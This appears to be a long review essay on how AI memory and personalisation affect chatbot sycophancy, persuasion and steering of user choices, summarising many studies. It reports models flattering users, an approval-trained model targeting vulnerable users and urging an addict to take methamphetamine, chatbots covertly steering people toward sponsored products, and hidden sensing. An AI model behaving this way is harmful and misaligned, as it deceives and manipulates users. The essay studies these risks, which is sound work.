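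Giving a model the full conversation can also increase sycophancy. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy on factual questions from 19% to 33%, about the same level as with the two best memory systems. The two benchmarks' results may differ because a passing remark about school is less likely to draw a correction than an openly stated misconception. Without a correction, the full dialogue would add nothing useful.

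### Real conversations and user profiles

Language models generated nearly all the users in these benchmarks. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, instead asked 38 American students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation or a short memory profile made from it, and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit forum posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

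The short profile generally had more effect than the conversation it came from. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy by 45 percentage points, compared with 12 for the full conversation. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 33 and 2 points. GPT-5.1 showed no clear change with either, and Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy changed with conversations but not with profiles. The researchers supplied the profiles with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the student, which is consistent with the MIST result about presentation.

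Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the model a student's conversation made no overall difference. The match was closer, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could work out the student's politics from the conversation. A model needs to know more about a person to echo their opinions than to excuse their behaviour, which it can do with very little information.

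*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run at Meta with 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. The researchers counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

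Someone else's profile made little difference, as expected if the information itself matters. Length did not explain the effect either. A conversation of about 24,000 words (32,000 tokens) on mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points on its own, and it weakened the profile's effect when inserted between the profile and the message. But personal conversation raised agreement by about 2 points even when it came from a different invented user, so some of the effect may come from a sociable tone rather than knowledge of the individual.

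Jain and colleagues found that unrelated text made two of their five models more agreeable. The result for one of those two, Llama 4 Scout, is less reliable because they had to discard more than half of the unrelated texts after the model responded with gibberish. The larger study is probably the better guide to the effect of length, at least for neutral technical material.

The two studies also differ on the size of the profile effect. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose sycophancy rose by 45 points in one and by less than 22 in the other. They used different questions, scoring and instructions. Together, they support the claim that a profile tends to make models more agreeable, but they do not give a single figure for ChatGPT or Claude as people use them. The near-zero result for Claude 4.6 Opus shows that a profile does not always make a model much more sycophantic.

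### What the fixes achieve

Several of these studies tried to reduce the problem without changing the underlying model. It is hard to stop a model from misusing memories while leaving it able to use them when they help. The table shows both sides of this trade-off. Its rows come from different tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Fix | Tested by | Effect on the fault | Effect on useful memory |
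|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or mistakes | Bensal and colleagues | Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41% to 27% | Accuracy in recalling facts fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's replies too | Bensal and colleagues | Fell from 41% to 20% | Rose to 75.2% |
| Replace the notes with a summary of what both sides said | Bensal and colleagues | Fell from 41% to 13% | Rose to 75.7% |
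| Show only memories that closely resemble the question | Pulipaka and colleagues | Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97% |
| Have another model choose the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | Sycophancy hardly changed | Failures rose from 19% to 27% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate | Xiang and colleagues | Accuracy when memory conflicted with evidence rose by 32 points with the full dialogue and 10 with one memory system | Accuracy on personalised questions fell by 13 to 21 points |
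| Ask the model "Are you sure?" | Xiang and colleagues | Average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points | Accuracy on personalised questions fell by 22 to 46 points |

Strict filtering works mainly by blocking nearly all use of memory. An assistant that fails to use 97% of helpful memories would overlook Anna's gluten allergy when she asked for a bakery. Hu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested five ways of screening or compressing memories before they reached the model. The methods that reduced misuse most also tended to harm recall, and none brought a memory system close to the score of a model without memory.

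The more promising fixes change what the system stores. A summary that includes the assistant's objection gives the model a reason not to repeat the user's mistake. But Bensal and colleagues tested this only as a replacement for Mem0, and their approach had no method for resolving contradictions as a history grew. When the system extracted notes from the assistant's replies, it often attributed the assistant's correction to the user, so its notes described a person who believed two incompatible things.

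Not every summary helps. The profiles in the MIT study were also summaries, but they increased sycophancy more than the full conversations did in three of the five models. Those profiles described the user, whereas Bensal and colleagues' summaries kept track of who had said what. A developer could combine summaries of the second kind with more precise instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve the instructions given to five models. It produced instructions to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's opinions as facts, which struck a better balance than instructions to ignore memories by default.

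MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a news article about the study by Jain and colleagues, lists other ideas from the researchers. Models could flag their own excessive agreement, and users could turn personalisation down during a long conversation. The study tested neither idea.

### A system built to persuade

In all these tests, the harm is a side effect of attempts to help the user. MERIT, the insurance-selling system described earlier, uses memory to change what a customer does. Kirti and colleagues gave it four memory stores for each customer, each of which gets a new entry every year.

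The *session* store holds a summary of the year's conversation, a short description of the customer and a record of whether she bought. The *persuadability* store holds estimates of her trust, her sensitivity to price, how close she is to deciding, and how she responds to logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals. The *strategy* store holds weights that rise or fall after each sales approach. The *concession* store records the opening price, the discounts she requested, the offers she received, the final outcome and which concessions worked.

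The system updates its estimate of trust gradually, so that one friendly message does not outweigh years of suspicion:

*x*ₜ = *γx*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *γ*)*s*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new estimate, *x*ₜ₋₁ is the old one, *s*ₜ is the level of trust suggested by the latest message, and *γ* determines how slowly the estimate changes. If *γ* were 0.9, a message showing complete trust (1) would raise an estimate of 0.50 to only 0.55.

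Before each reply, the system searches the session store for conversations relevant to the customer's latest message and the three turns before it. Similarity of meaning counts for 80% of the ranking and shared words for 20%. The system takes the two best matches and adds neighbouring conversations from the same year or the next. From the other three stores, it always supplies a combined record of the customer's persuadability, the strategies that worked and her past concessions, whatever she has just asked about. The library of sales explanations described earlier is in addition to these four stores.

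With the large sales model, the AI judge gave a plain running summary nearly the same grade as MERIT. With the small model, three human annotators judged MERIT better than the running summary at advancing the sale in 51 of 75 comparisons and worse in 15. An elaborate log may therefore help a small model more than a large one.

One result casts doubt on the explanation for MERIT's success. When Kirti and colleagues removed any one of the four stores, or the library of explanations, the average grade fell from 4.1 to between 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5. The same small model scored 3.2 with no memory. It is hard to see why a salesperson who lacks only the record of discounts, for example, should do worse than one who knows nothing about the customer. The parts may depend on one another in a way the paper does not explain, or the incomplete prompts may have disrupted the model's responses.

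Annotators wrote some of the fictional customers' lines, and experts checked the insurance details. No real customers took part, so the results do not show that MERIT's replies would sell more insurance.

### Predicting what will persuade real people

The work on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Real people reported which arguments had changed their minds, but the models only predicted which arguments had done so. Park and colleagues found smaller gains with two other models than the gain described in the previous section. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score improved from 35% to 40%, and GPT-4o mini's from 25% to 28%. However, GPT-4o mini became slightly worse at ranking a successful comment above an unsuccessful one.

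Even these gains required special training. The researchers had a model write several profiles of the same person, checked which led to better predictions, and trained the model to write more like those. They also scored each old message by whether profiles that included it worked well. Simple demographic profiles were much less useful. The least useful messages were more likely than the most useful ones to share the topic of the argument. A memory feature that looks for notes on the same subject as the question may therefore miss the ones that would help someone persuade the user.

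The three models also differed in which messages they scored as useful. On average, any two models shared little more than one of their five highest-scoring messages, and their overall rankings were almost unrelated. If a person's history clearly showed how to change her mind, we might expect different models to score the same messages highly. These results suggest that the history contains only weak information about how to persuade her, or that each model can use only certain parts of that information.

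### What training on approval can teach

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated one way an ordinary assistant might start looking for people's weaknesses by itself, which neither MERIT nor the prediction work shows. They trained small language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, who asked for things such as emotional support or help with a booking. Some of the users would reward harmful or deceptive answers. One trained model told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

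Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with the others, so the average conversation looked fine. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad examples sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to reveal the problem.

The experiment used small models from 2024, and their users were programs that the researchers had made vulnerable. It shows that training on approval can lead a model to target susceptible users, but it doesn't show that this has happened in a commercial assistant. The models had to identify these users from clues in the conversation. In an assistant with memory, a stored profile could supply such clues before the conversation starts.

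The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was too flattering and agreeable in general, and there is no sign that it targeted vulnerable people.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since looked for the same pressure in the data that developers use for training. In three large collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers by 11 percentage points in one collection, 9 in another and less than 2 in the third. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on moral claims that deserved correction, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. In a collection that sampled people from five countries to capture diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. The preference for agreement seems to depend heavily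 on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging.

Developers also use AI models to grade answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on these instructions and, in a separate run, on instructions that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposite ones. This gap of 3 points was up from 0.3 points after ten steps.

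The 3-point difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment supports the idea that training can make a model more agreeable without anyone intending it. It did not test whether a model would learn to treat some users differently, so the targeting in the 2024 simulation, which is the more worrying result, remains less well tested.

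### How agreement can turn into steering

A sycophantic assistant bases its answer on what the user already believes, whereas an assistant that steers the user bases it on some other goal. The sycophancy tests measure how much a user's record changes the model's answers. They don't measure how much the model can influence the user, which is what an advertiser would want to know. A model could therefore do badly on all of these benchmarks without ever persuading anyone of anything new.

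An assistant can steer users by choosing which of their views to agree with. Suppose Anna told her bank's assistant in March that she wanted the best interest rate and in May that she needed access to her money, and it stored both statements. If the assistant earns a commission on a two-year savings product, it can remind her of the first wish and praise her for thinking long term. It would be agreeing with a view she sincerely holds while leading her to the product the bank prefers. A test that looks only for agreement with false claims would not detect this.

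Control over the notes could have the same result. In MIST, the notes led to correct answers as well as wrong ones. When the simulated user was right and GPT-5.2 had at first been wrong, Mem0's notes moved it to the correct answer on 87% of the moral questions, although there were only about ten such questions. If a model gives this much weight to its memory, someone who can add or reword an entry may be able to change its later advice without changing the model. For example, a false note that Anna "prefers accounts with fixed terms" would make a biased recommendation seem to suit her.

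An assistant that agrees with a person's record may even overrule the person, as did the assistants described earlier that resisted or rewrote a user's request. *When History Overrides Intent* tested six models in this situation. The models generally kept the view they had formed from the earlier exchanges, but they differed in whether and how they acted on it.

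## Short experiments on whether knowing a person makes a chatbot more persuasive

Researchers usually test whether personal information makes a chatbot more persuasive by recruiting people online, asking their views on an issue, having them talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes, and then asking again. They randomly choose which participants the chatbot receives information about. Unlike tests on models alone, these experiments measure effects on people.

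The two best-known results seem to contradict each other, largely because their figures come from different comparisons. In one experiment, GPT-4 with a few facts about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading her. In another, about 85 times as large, personal information increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

### GPT-4 in debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*) ran 600 debates with 900 participants. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. They were then randomly assigned a side to argue, regardless of their own view, and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.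 GPT-4 was instructed to use these details "astutely" to make its case more convincing. After about ten minutes of debate, participants rated the proposition again.

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal details with human opponents who didn't. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Two equally persuasive opponents should each come out ahead half the time, ignoring ties, so the odds are 1 to 1. Odds 81.2% higher than that, about 1.81 to 1, mean that personalised GPT-4 came out ahead 64% of the time. The margin of error was wide, from 26% to 161% higher odds.

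This comparison changes both the debater and the information, so the effect of the information has to be measured by comparing GPT-4 with and without the details. Without them, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than the human baseline, a gap that chance could easily explain. Dividing the estimate with the details by the estimate without them suggests that the details raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. If the details made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 4 times in 100. The usual cutoff is 5 in 100, so the result only just passes, and the true gain could be very small. Human debaters' odds were 16% lower with the same details than without them, a difference that chance could also explain.

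It is also hard to say how GPT-4 used the personal details. In every group except the one that faced personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been randomly assigned to argue. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from keeping people from convincing themselves of their assigned side, rather than from persuading them of its own. GPT-4's style was much the same with the details as without, by standard measures such as emotional tone and analytical language, so if the details helped, they presumably changed which arguments it chose.

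Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants to compare how persuasive language models and people are. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. On average, then, the two were about equally persuasive, although results varied a great deal between studies. Only one of the seven, by Salvi and colleagues, personalised any messages, so the pooled figure can't show whether personalisation works.

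*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by a language model with ones written by a human expert, all aimed at people with particular personality traits. The 400 participants preferred the model's version 51% of the time and the expert's 49%. Both versions aimed at the same trait, so the result suggests that a model can tailor an advertisement about as well as a professional, but not that tailoring makes advertisements work better.

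### A much larger test of political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 adults in the UK to rate their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Most participants then talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. Others read a fixed message, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group.

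To measure personalisation, the researchers compared conversations where the model had information about the participant with conversations where it had none. Personalised conversations moved opinion 0.43 points more (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64). With so many participants this counts as a clear effect, but it is less than a twentieth of the average shift per conversation.

The researchers tried three ways of using the information, none of which added more than one point. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating, and the written reasons for it, to the model's instructions. The second was to train models on persuasive past conversations, about half of which came with such information plus nine further items, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the third, a separate model read the same kinds of information and predicted which of at least 12 possible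 replies would persuade the participant most. This method resembles the insurance-selling system that kept a log of what worked on each customer, but this one learned from other people's conversations rather than from a history with the same person.

Other changes had much larger effects. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Choosing the best of many candidate replies, even without personal information, raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but their claims were also less reliable. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims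 that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, relative to the control group, remained. This is good evidence that a single conversation can have a lasting influence, but not that personalised influence lasts longer, because the figure describes conversations with GPT-4o in general.

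The results of the two experiments are compatible. Both found that personal information made the chatbot more persuasive, but the debate experiment was too small to distinguish a large gain from a tiny one. The larger experiment therefore gives the better estimate of how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes in a political conversation when it knows basic facts about a person and their stated opinions.

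The format may matter as well. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants gave their own views, so their messages could soon reveal what they thought and why, even to a model that started with no information about them. The debaters argued randomly assigned sides, so their words would have revealed less about them, and a list of personal facts could add more. If this explanation is right, personal information adds least when people can say what they think, as they usually do with an assistant. An assistant's memory could still contain things that would never come up in a nine-minute chat about tax policy.

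### When tailoring fails

Two experiments from 2026 tested personalisation outside ordinary political debates. In one, *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot built on the model DeepSeek. The chatbot knew the participant's demographic details, their view of the food's risks, both, or neither. Attitudes improved in all four groups. Only the chatbot with both kinds of information did better than the one with neither, and mainly among people who already had a positive view of the risks and so needed the least persuading.

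In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) wanted a topic nobody had an opinion on yet, since people often ask assistants about unfamiliar subjects. They invented a city, Harborview, that was planning flood barriers, and told 407 British participants that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. The participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They answered both questions again after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

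The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but varied how it presented them. For half of the participants, it referred to their job, field of study or hobbies and explained its points with analogies from that background. Independently of this, half got a warm version that praised their questions and used emojis, while the others got a neutral version.

The neutral assistant that didn't mention anyone's background reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding personal references alone made it about 7 points less persuasive, and adding warmth alone had a similar effect. With both, it was roughly as persuasive as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background may suit a warm assistant but seem out of place in a neutral one. The references may also have diluted the argument, since they made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything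 about the budget. After the researchers adjusted for length and readability, it was no longer clear that references or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive.

The participants' decisions followed a different pattern. Among those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the chat, and neither the references nor the warmth made a detectable difference. Because every group talked to the assistant, the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their minds if simply asked again. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so random changes of mind are unlikely to explain most of the shift.

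This experiment shows that clumsy personalisation can backfire. An assistant that announces it will explain flood risk through someone's interest in gardening may sound odd. The assistant in the experiment had no information about what the participants feared, how they made decisions or whether they had approved the budget. Anna's assistant, by comparison, could use her money worries without mentioning them.

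Yazan and colleagues also explain why some earlier research may have overstated the effect of personalisation. In a well-known experiment on conspiracy beliefs, every persuasive conversation was personalised, so there were no unpersonalised ones for comparison. In a series of experiments on political persuasion, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy until the researchers added a group whose chatbot didn't personalise and found no significant difference between the two groups.

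### Who persuades whom

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured changes in the chatbot's position as well as the person's. They recruited 266 people in the US and gave each a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which began on the opposite side. In some of these debates, GPT-4o had the person's demographic details, one-sentence self-description, two personality measures, survey answers, and opinion on the topic with their reasons for it.

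On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.75 points after reading the statement, 0.87 after debating the standard chatbot and 0.93 after debating the personalised one. Neither chatbot's effect was clearly different from the statement's. When the chatbots were asked for their own ratings after the debate, these had changed more than the participants' had, by 1.19 points for the standard version and 1.48 for the personalised one, mostly towards the participant's position.

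Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts in both the people and the chatbot. The claim about the people is weak, because the personalised and standard groups differed by only 0.06 points, far too little for a study of this size to detect. The measure also ignored direction, so someone who became more certain of her original view counted as having changed as much as someone who moved towards the chatbot's.

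The chatbot's shift towards the user's view is better established, and it fits the tests in which a user's profile made models more agreeable. It also suggests why personalisation may add little to persuasion. Information about a person can help a model find an argument that suits her, but it can also make the model give way. Participants noticed that the gap between their views and the chatbot's had narrowed, but they underestimated by how much. A user whose assistant shifts towards her view in this way may take its agreement as independent confirmation that she was right.

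### Information people did not knowingly provide

In the experiments so far, participants typed in the information themselves. A system could also pick up information that people never chose to give, which would be more worrying.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested this with 24 participants in virtual-reality headsets that could measure heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the participant's opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the participant's measurements after each turn, with instructions to guess the participant's state, adapt its tone, and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

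While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). These differences are large but come from very few people.

It isn't clear that the bodily signals caused these effects. The comparison version of the chatbot had neither the signals nor the instructions to adapt, so the instructions may have contributed. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the signals. This shows that the combination changed what the chatbot wrote, but not that it identified anyone's emotions correctly. With the signals, the chatbot also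 asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might be more persuasive regardless of the listener's emotional state. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heartbeat data.

After the participants learned about the sensing, the difference in their ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear sign that the chatbot moved their opinions less. Disclosure might therefore not protect people, since they could think less of a persuader and still be persuaded. However, the disclosed conversations always came last, so tiredness or practice could also explain the drop. Even when they knew about the sensing, participants found its influence hard to detect. One said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

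Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested hidden personalisation outside the laboratory. They ran AI-controlled accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people award a delta to comments that change their minds, without telling the users or moderators. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, one model read the recipient's posting history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, and another model used these guesses to tailor the reply.

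A short draft of the results reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by human users. Human users choose which posts to answer, so this was not a randomised comparison. Tailored AI comments did barely better than generic ones, and this is the comparison that matters for personalisation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that AI can persuade people in a real forum than that it needs to know who they are to do so.

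The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and many users were furious. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. Without a full paper, other researchers can't properly check how the accounts chose posts or how accurate the guesses about people were, so the draft's results are best treated as tentative. The episode does show that a small team could spend months profiling strangers from things they had written for other purposes, and using the profiles to try to change their minds, before the public found out.

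### What "personalised" has meant

These experiments differ widely in what they count as knowing a person. Salvi and colleagues used six demographic facts. Hackenburg and colleagues added people's opinions and their reasons for them, while Yazan and colleagues used a job, a field of study or a hobby. *Tailored Truths* (2025) used demographic details and personality traits, and in one version combined them with an AI agent that provided statistics. Any success of that version can't be attributed to the personal details alone.

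There is no reason to expect all of these to have the same effect. Knowing someone's age is useful only if people of different ages respond to different arguments, and even then it is a rough guide to how any one person will respond. Yazan and colleagues cite the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who argue that tailoring a message to a characteristic should have little effect unless the person considers that characteristic important. Someone's opinion is more directly relevant, but a chatbot can learn it by asking. A personality score describes how someone tends to behave but doesn't capture her current concerns.

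The comparison groups differ just as much. A personalised chatbot may look more impressive when compared with a human stranger than with the same chatbot without the personal information. The studies also measure different outcomes, such as agreement with a political statement, confidence in experts or a rating of how persuasive the chatbot seemed. Results can differ between measures even among the same people. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, personal references changed confidence but not decisions.

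The evidence suggests that conversations with a chatbot can shift opinions, and that a short profile of the person usually adds little to a good argument. This counts against the strongest claims about personalisation, particularly the idea that a few facts about a person are enough to make her easy to persuade. It also suggests that an assistant with no memory could be persuasive.

These short experiments are much weaker evidence about assistants that remember their users. The chatbot had no earlier conversations with the participant and at most a few minutes to learn what persuaded her. Apart from one eight-week field experiment with a familiar assistant, hardly anyone has tested the effect of months of private conversation, which would include what the user had confided and how she had reacted to past advice.

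The experiments were also too short for trust to build up. Most of them tested persuasion on public issues, on which people often have settled views and have already heard the main arguments. Private decisions about money or shopping may be easier to influence, or they may be harder because the person will bear the consequences.

None of these experiments gave the chatbot a stranger's details in place of the participant's own. Doing so would be a simple way to test whether accurate information makes a chatbot more persuasive or whether people respond to any sign of personal attention.

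## Evaluations of whether models can steer choices

Changing an answer on an opinion scale has no consequences for a participant, so it is weak evidence of what she would do with her own money. Three research groups have therefore given chatbots a goal hidden from participants and recorded what the participants decided. Google DeepMind studied decisions about public policy, investments and food supplements. A Princeton team studied people choosing an e-book, and a group led from Beijing and Hong Kong used imaginary purchases and personal problems.

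None of these chatbots had talked with its participants before, so the results show how far a model can steer people it has no history with. These results are the baseline for judging what memory adds.

### Google DeepMind's test in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a fund of large, established companies and a riskier fund of newer ones. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

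About a third of the participants then turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side. In one version, the researchers gave Gemini only this goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. In the other, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants marked their position again and had two ways to act on it, one of which involved money. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra payment of about a dollar on their investment plan, with a chance of doubling or halving it. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds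 and supplements were invented, but participants learned this only at the end.

The researchers measured efficacy by comparing the chatbot groups with the card group. For participants who began on the opposite side, they checked whether the person crossed the midpoint of the scale. Participants who were neutral or already leaned the intended way had to move at least half the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80. The table shows how many of those who began on the opposite side switched, and how many of all participants committed money.

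| Outcome | Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot with a goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot had its largest effect in finance, where the odds of changing sides were more than three times as high as with the cards. Finance was also the only topic on which the chatbot clearly changed what people did with money, but the result is ambiguous because participants staked their dollar on whatever plan they had settled on, including one the chatbot had argued against. The conversation may simply have made them more confident in their own plans. In the policy studies, about 40% signed a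 petition after talking to either chatbot, compared with 34% after reading the cards.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own summary, King (2026) writes that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the chatbot with manipulative tactics changed more people's minds about supplements (55%) than about policy (49%). The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, so the ranking of the three topics depends partly on the cards.

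Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to take action on policy and health, although their existing views strengthened less. But this comparison pooled people who read cards with people who used the chatbot, so it shows how each population responded to one-sided information rather than to AI specifically.

No group talked to a chatbot that had no goal. Some of the effect in finance may come from being able to ask questions about an unfamiliar decision, which could make people more willing to change their plans whatever the chatbot's goal was.

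### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model count the replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, social pressure, attacks on an out-group, and attempts to make people doubt either their own perception or the sources around them. In the policy conversations, the only ones checked for cues, 30.3% of replies contained at least one when Gemini was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was given only a goal.

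The first version produced manipulative replies more than three times as often as the second, but the two had nearly the same effect on people's policy views, petitions and donations. The small differences could be due to chance. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No manipulative cue was clearly linked to what people did afterwards.

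One explanation is that people were persuaded mostly by ordinary arguments, which both versions could make. Another is that appeals to guilt put people off. Gemini may also have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting, rather than causing the resistance by doing so. The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

Errors in counting the cues may also have hidden a real connection between them and success. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear, expert-labelled examples, but it agreed with ordinary people on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. If many labels are wrong, even a cue that works will appear only weakly related to success.

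On health, instructions to manipulate did raise the share of people who changed sides, from 41% to 55%. However, nobody counted cues in those conversations, and participants also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable and more engaging, which may be why it persuaded more of them.

In the policy studies, the version given only a goal used few obvious tricks but changed about as many minds as the other version. A developer who counts manipulative phrases could therefore miss an assistant that steers people by other means.

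### Sponsored books

The lead researcher of the GPT-4 debate experiment has since studied persuasion in shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. Of the books each person saw, the researchers secretly chose a random fifth to count as sponsored. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books suited the reader no better than the others on average. Without steering, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so any clear excess measures steering.

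Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others used a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. A third group used the same chatbot with instructions to persuade them to take the sponsored book. In a second study, participants used a chatbot that tried to persuade them and either labelled the sponsored books or tried to hide what it was doing. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers found no clear differences between the models.

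| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

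Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference to people's choices, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. An advertiser would therefore gain much more from controlling what the chatbot writes than from the chat format alone.

The chatbots rarely made demonstrably false claims. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They praised the sponsored book and linked it to tastes the reader had mentioned, but described the other books flatly and added warnings. Anna's assistant could use the same technique when she compares savings accounts, by explaining at length why one suits her and giving each of the others a single lukewarm line.

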